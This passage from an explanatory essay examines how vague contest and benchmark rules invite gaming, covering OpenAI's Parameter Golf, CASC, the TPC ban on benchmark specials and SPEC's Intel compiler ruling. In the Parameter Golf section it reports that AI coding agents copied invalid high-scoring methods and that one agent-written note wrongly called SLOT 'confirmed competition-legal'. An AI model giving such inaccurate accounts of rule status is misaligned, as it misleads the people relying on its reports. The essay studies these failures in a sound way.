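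The accounting results also depend partly on consequences. People who prepare company accounts may face auditors, regulators and lawsuits, so they have reason to fear that someone will question a generous reading. If no panel examines the entries, entrants have no such reason and are likely to read a vague clause as leniently as the tax professionals read theirs.

Entry is also voluntary, so a research group that dislikes a contest's conditions can enter another contest, whereas few taxpayers can leave the country to avoid an uncertain law. Honest groups with cautious lawyers may be the first to leave. But an organizer can require entrants to submit their code, and can refuse a prize without having to justify a 60 percent penalty.

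The most important difference is that an organizer can replace the test. If an organizer suspects that an entrant fitted a program to 100 algebra problems, it can run the program on another 100 of the same kind, and any advantage that depended on the old problems will disappear. Accountants have no such experiment to show whether a lease is "really" a purchase, so they have to argue about it. Creative compliance is therefore less rewarding than in tax, where a scheme that survives challenge keeps its full value. But new problems don't remove an advantage that comes from the grader. The CoreWars program that learned during a fixed block of 100 rounds would have kept much of its advantage against new opponents as long as the organizer kept the same schedule.

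## What happened to the rules of OpenAI's Parameter Golf

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI ran the Parameter Golf contest, which set exact limits on size and time but also gave the organizers a vague power to disqualify entries that went against its spirit. Within a week, some entrants were following the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose, and the organizers had to decide which scores to believe.

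Entrants had to train a small language model in at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The code and compressed model together could take up at most 16 MB. Every model then had to predict the same sample of FineWeb, a large collection of web text. OpenAI's terms (2026) set the contest dates as 18 March to 30 April. According to Runpod, a cloud company that supported the contest, OpenAI could invite standout participants to job interviews.

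A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If the token that actually comes next had probability p, it costs −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and 1/8 costs three. The score is the total cost divided by the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = −Σ log₂ p ÷ number of bytes

Lower scores are better. OpenAI's baseline model scored 1.2244, equivalent to giving each correct byte a probability of about 0.43. In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) analysed 2,037 submissions and put the best verified score before the deadline at 1.058, equivalent to a probability of about 0.48. Runpod gives the winner's score as 1.0565.

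### Exact limits and an invitation to be creative

The numerical limits looked easy to check. The contest guide on the documentation platform Mintlify allows ten minutes for training and another ten for evaluation, in which the model predicts the test text. A new record must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and include enough repeated runs to show that the gain is unlikely to be luck.

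OpenAI was much more relaxed about evaluation methods. According to the list of common questions in Mintlify's guide, creative evaluation strategies "are explicitly encouraged", and entrants later quoted a line that evaluation methods "are unrestricted". But OpenAI could disqualify runs that were "not in the spirit of the challenge". The guide's example was training with thousands of random seeds and reporting only the best result.

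That trick would have gained very little. In one entry run with three seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0006, so the best of 1,000 runs would be only about 0.002 bits per byte better than the average. The methods that later caused trouble improved scores by up to one bit per byte.

The terms let OpenAI resolve any ambiguity "in its sole discretion", and entrants waived the right to claim that the rules were ambiguous. The terms also excluded submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means". Yet most submitters mentioned using AI coding agents, which OpenAI welcomed. The exclusion was probably boilerplate from other contests, but a literal reading might have disqualified much of the field.

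### Scoring the same text more than once

Entrants could use test-time training, in which a model keeps learning during the test, as long as it learned only from tokens it had already been scored on. Similarly, someone guessing a novel word by word would find chapter two easier after seeing the names in chapter one.

Sarimsaljook's *Record* (2026) went further. (Entrants put "Record" in a title to claim a new best score, so several disputed entries share the word.) The program went through the test text three times, adapting the model differently each time, and counted the best of the three results for each token. It scored 1.0523 in the contest's first week, when the official record was 1.1233.

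Another participant objected that nobody may choose a prediction after learning how good it was. Sarimsaljook replied that each pass obeyed the rules and that evaluation methods were unrestricted, and compared the method to the usual practice of scoring text in overlapping windows, where the model sees each token several times. But that practice fixes in advance which window will count for each token. valerio-oai, an OpenAI organizer, closed the entry, comparing the method to training on the test set.

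That ruling did not settle the next case, himanshudongre's *Record* (2026), which scored 0.1434. Participants were debating it on 26 March. The program recorded which sequences of tokens occurred in the test text, then used the full record to rescore the early parts. The entrant pointed out that the model never changed and that nobody picked the better of two scores. Everything in the second pass had also been "evaluated" in the first.

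It was unclear from the rules whether "evaluated" meant scored once and not revisited, or processed in any order within the time limit. The organizer closed this entry too, because it predicted test tokens using those same tokens. The entrant had already offered to report only the first pass if the organizers objected.

### Probabilities that added up to more than one

Many other entries went through the text only once but used a cache, a table of token sequences that had already appeared. Web pages repeat a lot of text, such as menus and cookie notices, so a cache can legitimately improve a model's predictions. If "cookies" has usually followed "accept all", the program can raise the probability of "cookies" the next time "accept all" appears.

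To save memory, these programs used hashing, which turns each sequence into a position in a fixed-size table. Different sequences sometimes landed on the same position, which mixed their counts. The programs also looked up only the token that actually came next, so they never computed the probabilities the table would have given to other tokens.

Suppose only two tokens are possible and the program gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever one turns up. Its loss on that token is just 0.15 bits. But it would have given the other token 0.9 as well, so its probabilities add up to 1.8. Dividing each by 1.8 gives 0.5, which means a loss of one bit, no better than tossing a coin. Sarimsaljook's method had a similar flaw. If one pass favours the first token and another favours the second, taking the better result credits the program with predicting both.

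RoyiRa's *Record* (2026) scored 0.1003 with such a cache, equivalent to giving each correct byte a probability of 0.93. Before the cache and test-time training, the same model scored 1.1271. The entry included a table showing that it met every limit:

| Limit | Allowed | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 600 seconds | 582 seconds |
| Evaluation time | 600 seconds | 593.3 seconds |
| Size | 16,000,000 bytes | 15,737,937 bytes |

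Its three runs scored between 0.1002 and 0.1003, so it easily met the statistical requirement as well. Repeating a run can reveal a lucky score, but not a scoring error that is the same every time.

The organizer disallowed the entry because the cache used the token being predicted to look up that token's probability and did not adjust the other tokens' probabilities correctly. *Community Review* (MatoTeziTanka, 2026) dates the leading decision against this kind of cache to 27 March, nine days after the contest opened.

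A participant reran a related entry by Idan3011 (2026) with correct probabilities, and its score rose from 0.3922 to 1.5134. The entry's model had scored 1.1478 without the cache, so the cache made its predictions worse.

Some participants had looked for a numerical solution. In *RFC*, abaybektursun proposed limiting the memory or the time per token that a program could use during evaluation. But *RFC* also reported that smaller tables, in which more sequences shared a position, could score better, so a memory limit might have rewarded the flaw. The missing requirement was that the probabilities add up to one.

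### Fitting the model to the tokens it was about to predict

By 1 April, entrants had moved on to a method called SLOT, which leaves the trained model unchanged but adds a small set of adjustable numbers to its output. For each stretch of text, it tunes these numbers to make the last tokens more probable, then scores those same tokens.

resouer's *Record* (2026) reached 0.9300 this way. A consultant who took part describes pushing the method further in anthonymaio's *Return to the Competition*:

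| Tuning steps per stretch | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1229 |
| 16 | 0.9462 |
| 24 | 0.8637 |
| 48 | 0.7406 |
| 64 | 0.6633 (one run, not submitted) |

Other settings also changed between these runs, so the number of steps doesn't explain all of the gain. At 64 steps, the program was fitting 1,536 numbers to 96 tokens, or 16 numbers per token. anthonymaio suspected that this would at some point become memorization of the test but didn't know where to draw the line.

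The existing rule on test-time training arguably covered SLOT, since the program learned from tokens before it was scored on them. But resouer's entry described the model as frozen, and someone could argue that tuning a few numbers outside the model was not training.

Another participant found a way to test the method without settling what "training" meant. In the flip test, the tester changes one of the tokens waiting to be scored and checks whether the predictions at other positions change. Predictions for earlier positions should not change, because the model should not have seen that token yet. The test found violations in every case. On 5 April, resouer withdrew the entry in favour of a version that tuned the numbers only on text it had already scored. This version scored 1.0046.

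A simpler way to use the test text in advance was to train on it openly. ndokutovich's *Record* (2026) trained the model on the test text ten times before compressing and submitting it. The entry scored 1.0600, against 1.0679 for a predecessor trained on it six times. After another participant challenged the entry, ndokutovich closed it, then reopened it on 10 April to await an official ruling, because someone else had submitted the same approach with 18 repetitions. Reviewers pointed out that the organizers had already ruled against such training in late March, and ndokutovich closed the entry again.

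Nobody could have spotted this entry from its score alone, because 1.0600 looked like ordinary progress. The best accepted score at the time was 1.0828, and the eventual winner's was 1.0565. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 scores below 0.9 from their analysis as suspected leaks of test data, but a cutoff like that would have missed this entry.

### The entrants write their own conditions

Around the end of March, participants began using a set of written conditions for valid entries, posted on the contest's GitHub site as issue 1017. Each condition rules out something that entrants had tried or would soon try:

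| Condition | Method it rules out |
|---|---|
| Predictions depend only on the model and earlier text | SLOT |
| The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one | Hashed caches |
| The program scores each token before learning from it | Training on the test text in advance |
| The program goes through the text once, from left to right | Best of three passes; rescoring early text |

These conditions are much more precise than "the spirit of the challenge", and they concern how a program makes predictions rather than which technique it uses, so an entrant can still use a cache or test-time training. An entry by renqianluo (2026) included results from test-time training and SLOT. A reviewer could therefore accept the test-time training result and reject the SLOT result.

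The SLOT dispute seems to have ended without a general ruling. In April, MatoTeziTanka listed seven entries awaiting one. But a record entry described in CodeSOTA's *PR #1493 · SP8192 + 3-Layer Recurrence + Parallel Residuals + Legal TTT* was submitted with a statement that it met all four conditions and used no SLOT, which suggests that entrants had come to treat the conditions as binding. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found no verified score below 1.0. OpenAI's retrospective, *What Parameter Golf taught us*, praises an entry that scored each piece of text before learning from it, and calls such approaches valid but in need of careful review.

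It is less clear whether OpenAI rejected resouer's revised method. The entry that used it scored 1.0046, which would have won easily, so the final ranking implies that OpenAI did not accept the entry. But the entry may have had other faults.

Even the written conditions left participants disagreeing about whether probabilities had to sum to one over tokens or over bytes. The question arose because a group of entries in late April combined a language model with an older compression method that predicts one byte at a time, so they had to convert probabilities for whole tokens into probabilities for single bytes.

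leon2k2k2k, in *PPM-D byte-level scoring is not a valid probability distribution*, explains why the conversion failed. Suppose two tokens of two bytes each begin with "a" and have probability 0.25 each, while the one-byte token "b" has probability 0.5. The entries gave each byte of a two-byte token the square root of the token's probability, or 0.5. The two tokens together then give "a" a probability of 1, and "b" still has 0.5, so the total is 1.5.

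The conversion made a model's score appear to improve from 1.08335 on its own to 1.03242 in combination. With a valid conversion, the combination scored 1.12144, worse than the model alone. One of the faulty entries was leon2k2k2k's own.

This also casts doubt on one of Paudel and Sheshappanavar's findings. They compared techniques among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10 and found that blending in predictions from token sequences helped most. But they included unverified scores as low as 0.9, and the faulty byte-level entries ranged from 0.90 to 1.014, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from invalid scoring.

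### Lost work, copied mistakes and a slow leaderboard

The ruling on caches applied retroactively. On 27 March, anthonymaio published an article about an entry that had scored 0.9642 with a cache, and by that evening the entry was at risk of disqualification. The consultant had five dollars left for computing.

On 2 April, anthonymaio received free computing credits and spent about $80 of them in one afternoon building the SLOT entries. Days later, another participant questioned whether the rules allowed SLOT. If the organizers rejected it, anthonymaio's best remaining entry would be one built on the fifth day of the contest, which scored 1.1229.

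Entrants could learn little from the leaderboard. According to anthonymaio, the organizers did not update it between 19 and 27 March, and it was still far behind in April. OpenAI warned in its terms that the leaderboard was "for entertainment purposes only" and might not show the current standings. Entrants therefore had to look at other people's unreviewed entries to find out what was possible, and they could easily take a high score there as evidence that a method was allowed.

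AI agents made this worse. OpenAI reports that when an invalid entry got an unusually good score, other agents sometimes copied the idea and built on it. In one public example, a participant working with Anthropic's model Claude saved a note on 4 April that SLOT was "confirmed competition-legal", citing resouer's entry and one by anthonymaio. Neither entry had official approval, and resouer withdrew theirs the next day. Two days after the withdrawal, another participant's notes still listed resouer's entry as open and changed SLOT's status from blocked to "de facto in use".

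At times OpenAI received hundreds of submissions a day, too many to inspect by hand without delaying the leaderboard. During the contest, it built a triage bot based on Codex, its coding agent, to monitor new entries and flag some for human review. OpenAI says it reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard. Paudel and Sheshappanavar count 61 verified entries, about 3 percent of the 1,810 they examined.

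Participants also built review tools. MatoTeziTanka used a program based on about 65 hand-reviewed entries to search other people's code for known violations and draft a review. The reviews included a request for entrants to report mistakes. A program can look for code that trains on test tokens before scoring them, but would have much more trouble recognizing a breach of "the spirit of the challenge".

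### Which failures came from vague wording

Most of the invalid scores came from imprecise rules. Numerical limits controlled an entry's size and speed, but the opening rules did not define a valid prediction. Requiring the program to fix its probabilities before seeing each token, and requiring those probabilities to add up to one, would have ruled out both the best-of-three method and the hashed caches. A sentence limiting programs to one pass would have settled the argument over the word "evaluated". The organizers may have thought these points too obvious to write down, since the score makes no sense without them.

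The guide also doesn't specify whether the 0.005-nat margin applies per token or per byte. Sarimsaljook converted an improvement of 0.071 bits per byte into 0.120 nats, which is about right per token. Another entrant converted 0.0073 bits per byte into 0.0051 nats, which is right per byte and barely exceeds the margin. The margin is about 0.007 bits per byte if it applies per byte, but if it applies per token, it is about 0.003 with the baseline's short tokens and 0.002 with the longer tokens that many later entries used. Under the per-token reading, entrants could therefore reduce the improvement they needed by changing their vocabulary.

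The ten-minute limit was clear but was a poor measure of computing power. When anthonymaio rented nominally identical chips in different places, one training step took 216 milliseconds in Japan and 91 in India. In ten minutes, that allows about 2,800 steps on the slower machine and 6,600 on the faster one. OpenAI's reruns could make the final comparison fairer, but entrants on slow machines still had less chance to find out how good their methods were.

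Vague wording also left entrants unsure what was allowed. OpenAI encouraged aggressive evaluation methods but reserved the right to reject any that violated the contest's spirit, without explaining how to tell which ones did. Someone considering SLOT could read the rules as allowing it or banning it. According to the guide, entrants could ask first without penalty, but that helped only if somebody answered in time.

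The vague power was still useful, because without some authority beyond the numerical limits, OpenAI might have had to rank the 0.1003 entry first. When the organizers did rule, they gave specific reasons, such as probabilities that did not add up correctly, which participants could turn into conditions for later entries.

The long wait for a ruling on SLOT had less to do with how the rules were worded. Once the flip test had shown that the original version used tokens it was not supposed to have seen, the organizers had the facts they needed to rule. Until they ruled, entrants had to guess whether to build on the method or abandon it.

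## Writing a standard that techniques must generalize

OpenAI reserved the right to reject Parameter Golf entries that went against "the spirit of the challenge", but entrants could not tell from that phrase whether it would accept a new method. Longer-running contests and benchmarks have more specific standards. The theorem-proving contest CASC requires techniques to help on unseen problems. The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which benchmarks databases, bans features that help only its benchmarks. SPEC, which benchmarks computer speed, requires the methods used in its tests to help other programs too.

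### CASC's clause on tuning

CASC takes its problems from TPTP, a public library of problems for theorem provers, and lets developers tune their systems beforehand on the same kind of computers it uses for the contest. But it requires techniques to be "general purpose, and expected to extend usefully to new unseen problems".

"Expected" means the panel must predict how a technique would do on problems that nobody has tried yet. "Usefully" presumably excludes a technique that would help on one new problem in ten thousand, but CASC doesn't say how often is enough. It also doesn't say what kind of new problems it means. A technique that works only on problems made up entirely of equations is useless for most of logic, but CASC has a separate division for such problems, and the technique may be fully general within that division. The sensible comparison is with new problems in the same division,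 though entrants have to infer this.

CASC adds two narrower bans. Entrants may not compute and store information about individual problems that might appear in the contest, or about their solutions. They also may not base a strategy (a set of choices about which reasoning steps to try first) on individual problems. These bans work almost like rules, because any problem-by-problem notes a reviewer finds in the code are a violation. The algebra program that stored which of eight strategies had worked on each published problem would break both bans, even though it contained no answers.

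In 2004, CASC used different wording:

| | 2004 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| What must be general purpose | Strategies and the way a system selects them | All techniques |
| What entrants may not store | Any information "specifically about TPTP problems" | Information about individual problems that might appear, or their solutions |
| What strategies may not depend on | The characteristics of "a few specific TPTP problems" | Individual problems or their solutions |
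| Limit on learning | No learning "at the individual problem level" | No "specialization to individual problems" |
| Duty to explain tuning | Not in the clause | Entrants must explain any tuning or training |

The old wording is hard to apply to a trained system. Suppose a developer records which strategies solve each of 5,000 library problems, then trains a program to predict the best strategy from a problem's features. Everything the program learns is information about individual TPTP problems. A strict reader could conclude that CASC had banned the whole procedure, although the same paragraph allowed automatic learning that generalized sufficiently. The current clause removes most of this tension by allowing a system to learn from individual problems as long as the result is not specialized to them.

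But the panel now has to judge the program that the training produced. Suppose it sorts the 5,000 problems into groups and assigns a strategy to each. With 20 groups, each strategy is based on an average of 250 problems, so the program has probably learned something general. With 2,000 groups, the average is 2.5 problems, and the program is close to a lookup table. The phrase "sufficient generalization" doesn't specify how many groups between 20 and 2,000 would be too many. If the program is a neural network, the panel can't count the groups and has to rely on results from new problems, which CASC favours when it selects problems for the contest.

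The rewording also opened a small gap. The 2004 rule banned relying on "a few specific" problems, which plainly ruled out a strategy built around three similar ones. Under the new wording, an entrant could argue that such a strategy does not depend on any individual problem, and the panel would have to rely on the words "general purpose" to reject it.

CASC entrants must describe their systems in writing and justify any tuning based on the characteristics of specific problems, so the people who know the most about the tuning have to explain it. CASC publishes the systems' source code after the contest so that rivals can check the explanations, but it trusts entrants that the code matches the program that ran.

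The panel may disqualify any system "deemed to be problem specific rather than general purpose". CASC doesn't specify how sure the panel must be, or whether the entrant gets the benefit of the doubt. It does promise to explain every disqualification in the competition report, and later entrants can use those explanations as precedents.

### Oracle's "discrete transactions"

In the early 1990s, the TPC's benchmarks TPC-A and TPC-B measured how many simple bank transactions a database could process per second. In 1992 Oracle announced version 7 of its database, with an optional feature called discrete transactions. The database normally keeps the old value of anything it changes, so that a long search already running still sees consistent data. A discrete transaction held back its changes until the end and kept no old values, which saved work.

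Levine (1992), who worked for Oracle's competitor Tandem, described in *Oracle TPC Benchmarks and "discrete transactions"* what customers would give up by using discrete transactions. A discrete transaction could not read its own changes, so Oracle's TPC-A program needed a workaround to retrieve the new account balance. A long search failed if it reached data that a discrete transaction had changed since the search began. Programmers also had to know how the database physically arranged its records, because a discrete transaction could change each block of storage only once.

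On one model of computer, Oracle's TPC-B score rose from 153 to 315 transactions per second between versions 6 and 7. It is unclear how much of this came from discrete transactions, since Oracle also changed how the benchmark looked up accounts and probably improved other parts of the database.

In April 1993 a consulting firm, the Standish Group, accused Oracle of adding the feature solely to inflate its TPC-A results. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) reports Standish's argument that typical customers wouldn't use the feature, so it "violated the spirit of the TPC". Oracle replied that it had followed the specifications to the letter. Because the specifications didn't mention the spirit of the TPC or "benchmark specials", the industry's name for features that serve only the benchmark, Oracle thought it unfair to accuse it of a violation.

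Oracle's best defence came from an employee of another competitor, the computer maker DEC. In the post *Re: Oracle threatens to sue Standish over an article*, Berenson (1993) reported that several parties had studied Oracle's results for violations and that the only challenge had failed. Berenson thought a ban on benchmark specials would be very subjective because they are "in the eye of the beholder". DEC's own database had features that helped only with large volumes of updates, and Berenson saw no reason to call those specials. Berenson also questioned how a vendor could prove that a feature was genuine, and asked whether it would have to produce one customer who used the feature, or two, or ten.

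This is a good argument against an undefined ban. Every optimization helps some programs and not others, so nobody can say whether it is general without naming the programs that matter. Discrete transactions could have helped businesses that process huge numbers of short transactions and run no long searches, but most of Oracle's customers probably gained nothing. Standish and Oracle could disagree indefinitely because the TPC had not said which customers TPC-A was meant to represent.

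### The ban on benchmark specials

In September 1993 the TPC passed Clause 0.2, which prohibits products and technologies "whose primary purpose is performance optimization of TPC benchmark results" if they lack "any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". Shanley paraphrases the clause as a ban on anything that improves benchmark results but not real-world performance.

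"Primary purpose" refers to the vendor's intention, which outsiders can rarely prove, while the paraphrase concerns only the effect. A compiler or database team that keeps testing its product on the same programs may tune it to them without meaning to, and the paraphrase covers that case. The word "any" is also a problem, since a vendor could defend almost any feature by finding one customer with an odd enough application.

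The TPC dealt with much of this by listing what a judge should consider. The specification of its later benchmark TPC-C, which contains the same ban, names the comparison class as users in the market that the benchmark represents. It asks whether the clear preponderance of the evidence shows a benchmark special, and no single factor decides the matter. Applied to discrete transactions, the main factors point in different directions:

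| Factor | Discrete transactions |
|---|---|
| Is the feature available and documented? | Yes, Oracle described it in its manual |
| Do restrictions limit its use outside the benchmark? | Yes, many |
| Does it fit poorly with the rest of the product? | Yes, it could make long searches fail |
| Does it exploit the benchmark's simplicity? | Probably, since the bank transactions suited its limits closely |
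| Does the vendor discourage its use? | No, Oracle recommended it where speed mattered most |
| Does it demand unusual skill? | Yes, Oracle itself described the users as "sophisticated" |
| Do customers in that market use it? | Disputed, with no published count |

On this evidence, a panel would probably have ruled against Oracle. But most of the evidence comes from a competitor, and the result might have been different if a few large banks had been using the feature in production. Under the list, a vendor needs more than one customer, which partly answers Berenson's question, but the TPC asks for a "significant number" and doesn't specify how many.

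The TPC never had to apply the clause to Oracle. The clause took effect for TPC-A and TPC-B in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn all its results rather than test the feature against it. Shanley notes that the TPC never formally decided whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special. The clause changed what Oracle did, but the case that prompted it set no precedent for other vendors.

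### SPEC and Intel's compiler

SPEC, by contrast, has applied its standard to thousands of results. Under this standard, rule 1.4 of the CPU 2017 rules, anyone who publishes a result implicitly claims that the methods behind it improve performance "for a class of programs larger than the SPEC CPU 2017 suites". The vendor must also recommend each method for a specified class of such programs.

SPEC admits in the rule that an exact line is "sometimes hard to draw", and requires the tester to have "a credible public claim" that some real applications may benefit. Taken literally, the rule is easy to satisfy. A suite plus one extra program already counts as a larger class, the rule sets no minimum improvement, and the tester need only claim that other applications "may" benefit.

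SPEC nevertheless used the rule against an Intel compiler. In February 2024 it added a note to results obtained with certain versions of the compiler, as ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) first reported. SPEC marked more than 2,600 results in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. SPEC wrote in the note that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up one benchmark, xalancbmk, with a transformation of "narrow applicability". The benchmark comes from a real program that converts XML documents into web pages and other formats. SPEC left the marked results in its database but said it would publish no more that used the optimization.

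Xalancbmk is one of ten tests in each of the two integer suites. One suite measures how fast a computer finishes single tasks, and the other measures how much work it completes per hour. The technology site Phoronix estimated that the optimization raised the overall score by 9 percent on the first suite and about 4 percent on the second, according to TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests*.

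A small change in the overall score can come from a large change in one test. The overall score is the geometric mean of the ten test scores, so multiplying one of them by k multiplies the overall score by k^(1/10). If only xalancbmk changed, its score rose by a factor of about 2.4 (1.09¹⁰) in the first suite and 1.5 (1.04¹⁰) in the second.

SPEC (2024) lists an April 2024 throughput result for a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server, tested with a later version of the compiler. The server's base score, which requires the same settings for every program, was 594. Its peak score, which allows settings tuned for each program, was 615. Another 4 percent would have raised the base score to 618, so a single narrow optimization could have added slightly more than the individual tuning did. Requiring uniform settings does not prevent this, because an optimization that acts on only one program does not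 slow down the other nine.

Phoronix found the optimization in compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0, so up to about two years passed before SPEC publicly ruled on it. In *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, ServeTheHome found that the optimization was gone from version 2023.2.3, which was already in general use, and suspected that SPEC had discovered the problem well before announcing it.

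ServeTheHome also showed how an outsider might have noticed. It compared two 60-core Intel processors of nearly identical design. The newer one had a higher clock speed and was tested with the newer compiler. It was faster on nine of the ten tests but markedly slower on xalancbmk. The two results came from servers by different makers, so the comparison can't measure the effect precisely, but a test that slows down while the other nine speed up deserves a closer look.

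Compiler writers learned from the ruling that they must not use knowledge of a benchmark's code and data, but not how widely a legitimate optimization must apply, which limits its usefulness as a precedent. In its note, SPEC did not describe the transformation or say how many other programs it had tried. It also objected to "narrow applicability", whereas the rule required only that an optimization help a class of programs larger than the suite. A transformation that helps three other programs could satisfy the rule and still be narrow.

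### The tests in SPEC CPU 2026

SPEC (2026) released a new set of benchmarks on 5 May 2026 and retired the old set on 17 November. Under the new rules, a method must still generate correct code for a class of programs larger than the benchmarks, and the vendor must still recommend it for such a class. But SPEC replaced the requirement that the method improve performance for a larger class with a ban on "benchmark specials". A special is a method tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that it "does not reasonably apply to independently written, real-world program code segments".

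Two tests settle the easier cases. Under test A, a method is a special if someone shows that it recognizes the benchmark from information such as its name, that the compiler contains part of the benchmark's code, or that the method depends on information that could only be obtained from the benchmark beforehand. Trying many compiler settings on the benchmarks does not count. Under test B, a method is not a special if it speeds up at least one independently written piece of real-world code by more than 1.75 percent. The tester compares the median of ten runs with the method on and off. A program that takes 200 seconds without the method would have to finish in less than about 196.6 seconds with it.

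| | Test B shown | Test B not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Test A shown | SPEC weighs further evidence | Benchmark special |
| Test A not shown | Allowed | SPEC weighs further evidence |

Other evidence against a method is that its conditions are so specific that a real program would hardly ever meet them. Evidence in its favour is that it helps significantly different code, including other SPEC benchmarks, or that an independent "community" compiler has adopted it. Adoption is a sensible indicator because people who maintain a shared compiler have little reason to accept code that helps only a competitor's test scores.

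Another indicator is the choice of "magic numbers", the fixed values that programmers build into an optimization. Suppose a compiler always splits a certain kind of loop into blocks of 48. It counts in the method's favour if a similar number is close to the best choice for some real program. But if 48 works best for one benchmark and 16 works best for every other program, the compiler writer probably found the number by experimenting on the benchmark.

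SPEC's finding about Intel's compiler fits test A closely. Intel could still have avoided an automatic ban by showing a 1.75 percent gain in one piece of real code, and the case would then have depended on the further evidence. Under the new rules, a vendor therefore needs one example, but that example does not always decide the case.

A precise threshold like this may be met by a trivial gain, because a "code segment" can be any portion of a program. If a routine takes 1 percent of a program's running time, speeding it up by 1.75 percent makes the whole program less than 0.02 percent faster, yet this would apparently pass test B. The test also ignores the size of the gain on the benchmark. A method that makes a benchmark 50 percent faster and one piece of outside code 2 percent faster is allowed unless somebody can show that test A applies.

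A vendor could also try thousands of code segments and report a lucky one. Suppose running times vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The difference between two medians of ten runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.53 percent, so a useless method would pass about once in 2,000 tries. SPEC can guard against this because it must be able to review the source code, build scripts and test inputs, and the gain would probably disappear if anyone repeated the measurement. The rules also forbid vendors from designing or altering a program so that it artificially resembles a benchmark.

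SPEC acknowledges that its definition and its tests may sometimes disagree and reserves the right to review such cases. The new text therefore remains a standard, but a vendor can now run a program ten times to answer many of the questions that a committee once had to judge.

### Drafting the clause

An organizer should first name the comparison class, since the Oracle dispute made no progress without one. The class should be the task that the benchmark represents, described so that an entrant could collect more examples of it. "New problems" is too loose, and "programs outside the suite" is too easy to satisfy. A contest for algebra programs might define the class by a published syllabus, and a software repair benchmark might define it as bugs reported in public projects after a certain date.

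The burden of proof matters most when nobody can establish the facts. If a panel examines 50 techniques and can't determine whether ten of them generalize, the burden of proof alone decides those ten. The entrant knows how the technique works and can usually find an example of it working outside the evaluation more easily than the panel can show that none exists. So it is reasonable to make the entrant produce one, as SPEC's test B does. But the organizer should have to prove misconduct before penalizing the entrant, much as HMRC has to prove that a tax arrangement is abusive.

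Factors help only if entrants can guess how the panel will combine them. Montana's speed law failed partly because its list of factors had no weights. The TPC's list has a similar weakness, although its preponderance-of-the-evidence question at least sets how convinced a judge must be. Under SPEC's approach, some facts settle the matter, and the panel weighs the rest only when those facts are missing or conflict. This approach is better where an organizer can manage it.

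For the algebra contest, the organizer might write:

> Every technique must be likely to help on new problems from the contest syllabus. Entrants may not use a technique that recognizes a particular published problem. If the panel questions any other technique, the entrant must show that it helps on 200 syllabus problems that the entrant did not write, and must let the panel repeat the comparison. The panel will then consider how many problems trigger the technique, whether the entrant chose its settings from the published problems alone, and whether its gain on other problems is at least half its gain on the published ones. For example, a program may choose a strategy based on the number of equations, but not based on a coefficient that occurs in only one published problem.

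The two examples at the end are especially useful because they apply the standard to the same kind of technique and reach opposite results. A ban on lookup tables would have been less useful as an example, since nobody doubts that they should be banned. The organizer could add more examples as disputes arise, such as a condition that fits five published problems out of 100.

Comparing the gains closes the gap in SPEC's test B. A technique that adds 30 points on the published problems and 2 points elsewhere generalizes slightly, but most of its effect is test-specific. The one-half threshold is arbitrary, and a sound technique could fall below it by chance in a small sample, so the draft makes it one consideration among several.

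Finding 200 suitable problems could take a doctoral student several days, while a company might already have them. So the panel should ask for the comparison only when it can say what looks suspicious, or offer to supply the problems itself.

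## Measuring whether a system generalizes

A panel can decide whether a technique "generalizes" by debating it or by running the system on problems the entrant has never seen. To create such problems, the organizer can write new ones, disguise or reword old ones, or withhold whole tasks until the entries are final. Each method gives the panel a number to use in applying a vague standard, but that number needs careful interpretation.

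### Fresh items at CASC

Entrants in the theorem-proving contest CASC can tune their systems to almost everything in the TPTP library. According to CASC's *Design and Organization*, the organizers release the contest's version of TPTP only after the contest has started. They fill half of each category with problems new in that version, if there are enough, and draw the rest at random from old and new problems. If a prover's stored strategies add 10 points on old problems and nothing on new ones, they add only 5 points to its score when half the problems are new.

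A new problem can still be a near copy of an old one. TPTP includes lists of very similar problems, and CASC limits how many can come from each. If a category needs N problems and L of the lists are long enough to dominate it, each list may supply at most N/(L + 1). With 100 problems and three long lists, each list supplies at most 25, so at least 25 problems come from elsewhere.

CASC ranks systems on a mix of old and new problems. An organizer who suspects a system of test-specific optimization can compare its scores on the two groups.

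### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose the algebra contest has 200 published problems and the organizer writes 200 fresh ones. A system solves 170 of the old problems (85 percent) and 150 of the fresh ones (75 percent), or 80 percent overall. If the two sets were equally hard for it, the difference between its scores would vary by chance with a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.04

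or 4 points. The gap of 10 points is 2.5 standard errors (z = 2.5), and luck alone would produce a drop that large about once in 160 tries.

A system may score lower on fresh problems simply because they are harder. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. The models' accuracy rankings stayed roughly the same, and the researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than years of tuning to the old ones. An organizer who had tested only one of those models could easily have accused its developers of cheating.

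The organizer can estimate the new problems' extra difficulty by giving both sets of algebra problems to other systems. If their scores fall by 6 points on average, the suspect's score fell only 4 points more than theirs, and z is about 1. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. This calculation treats the 6-point average as exact. It also assumes that the other entrants haven't tuned their systems to the old problems, because a fall caused by that tuning would look like extra difficulty. CASC's difficulty ratings have the same weakness because they depend on how well existing systems do. If those systems are tuned to the old problems, an old problem will be rated easier than an equally hard new one.

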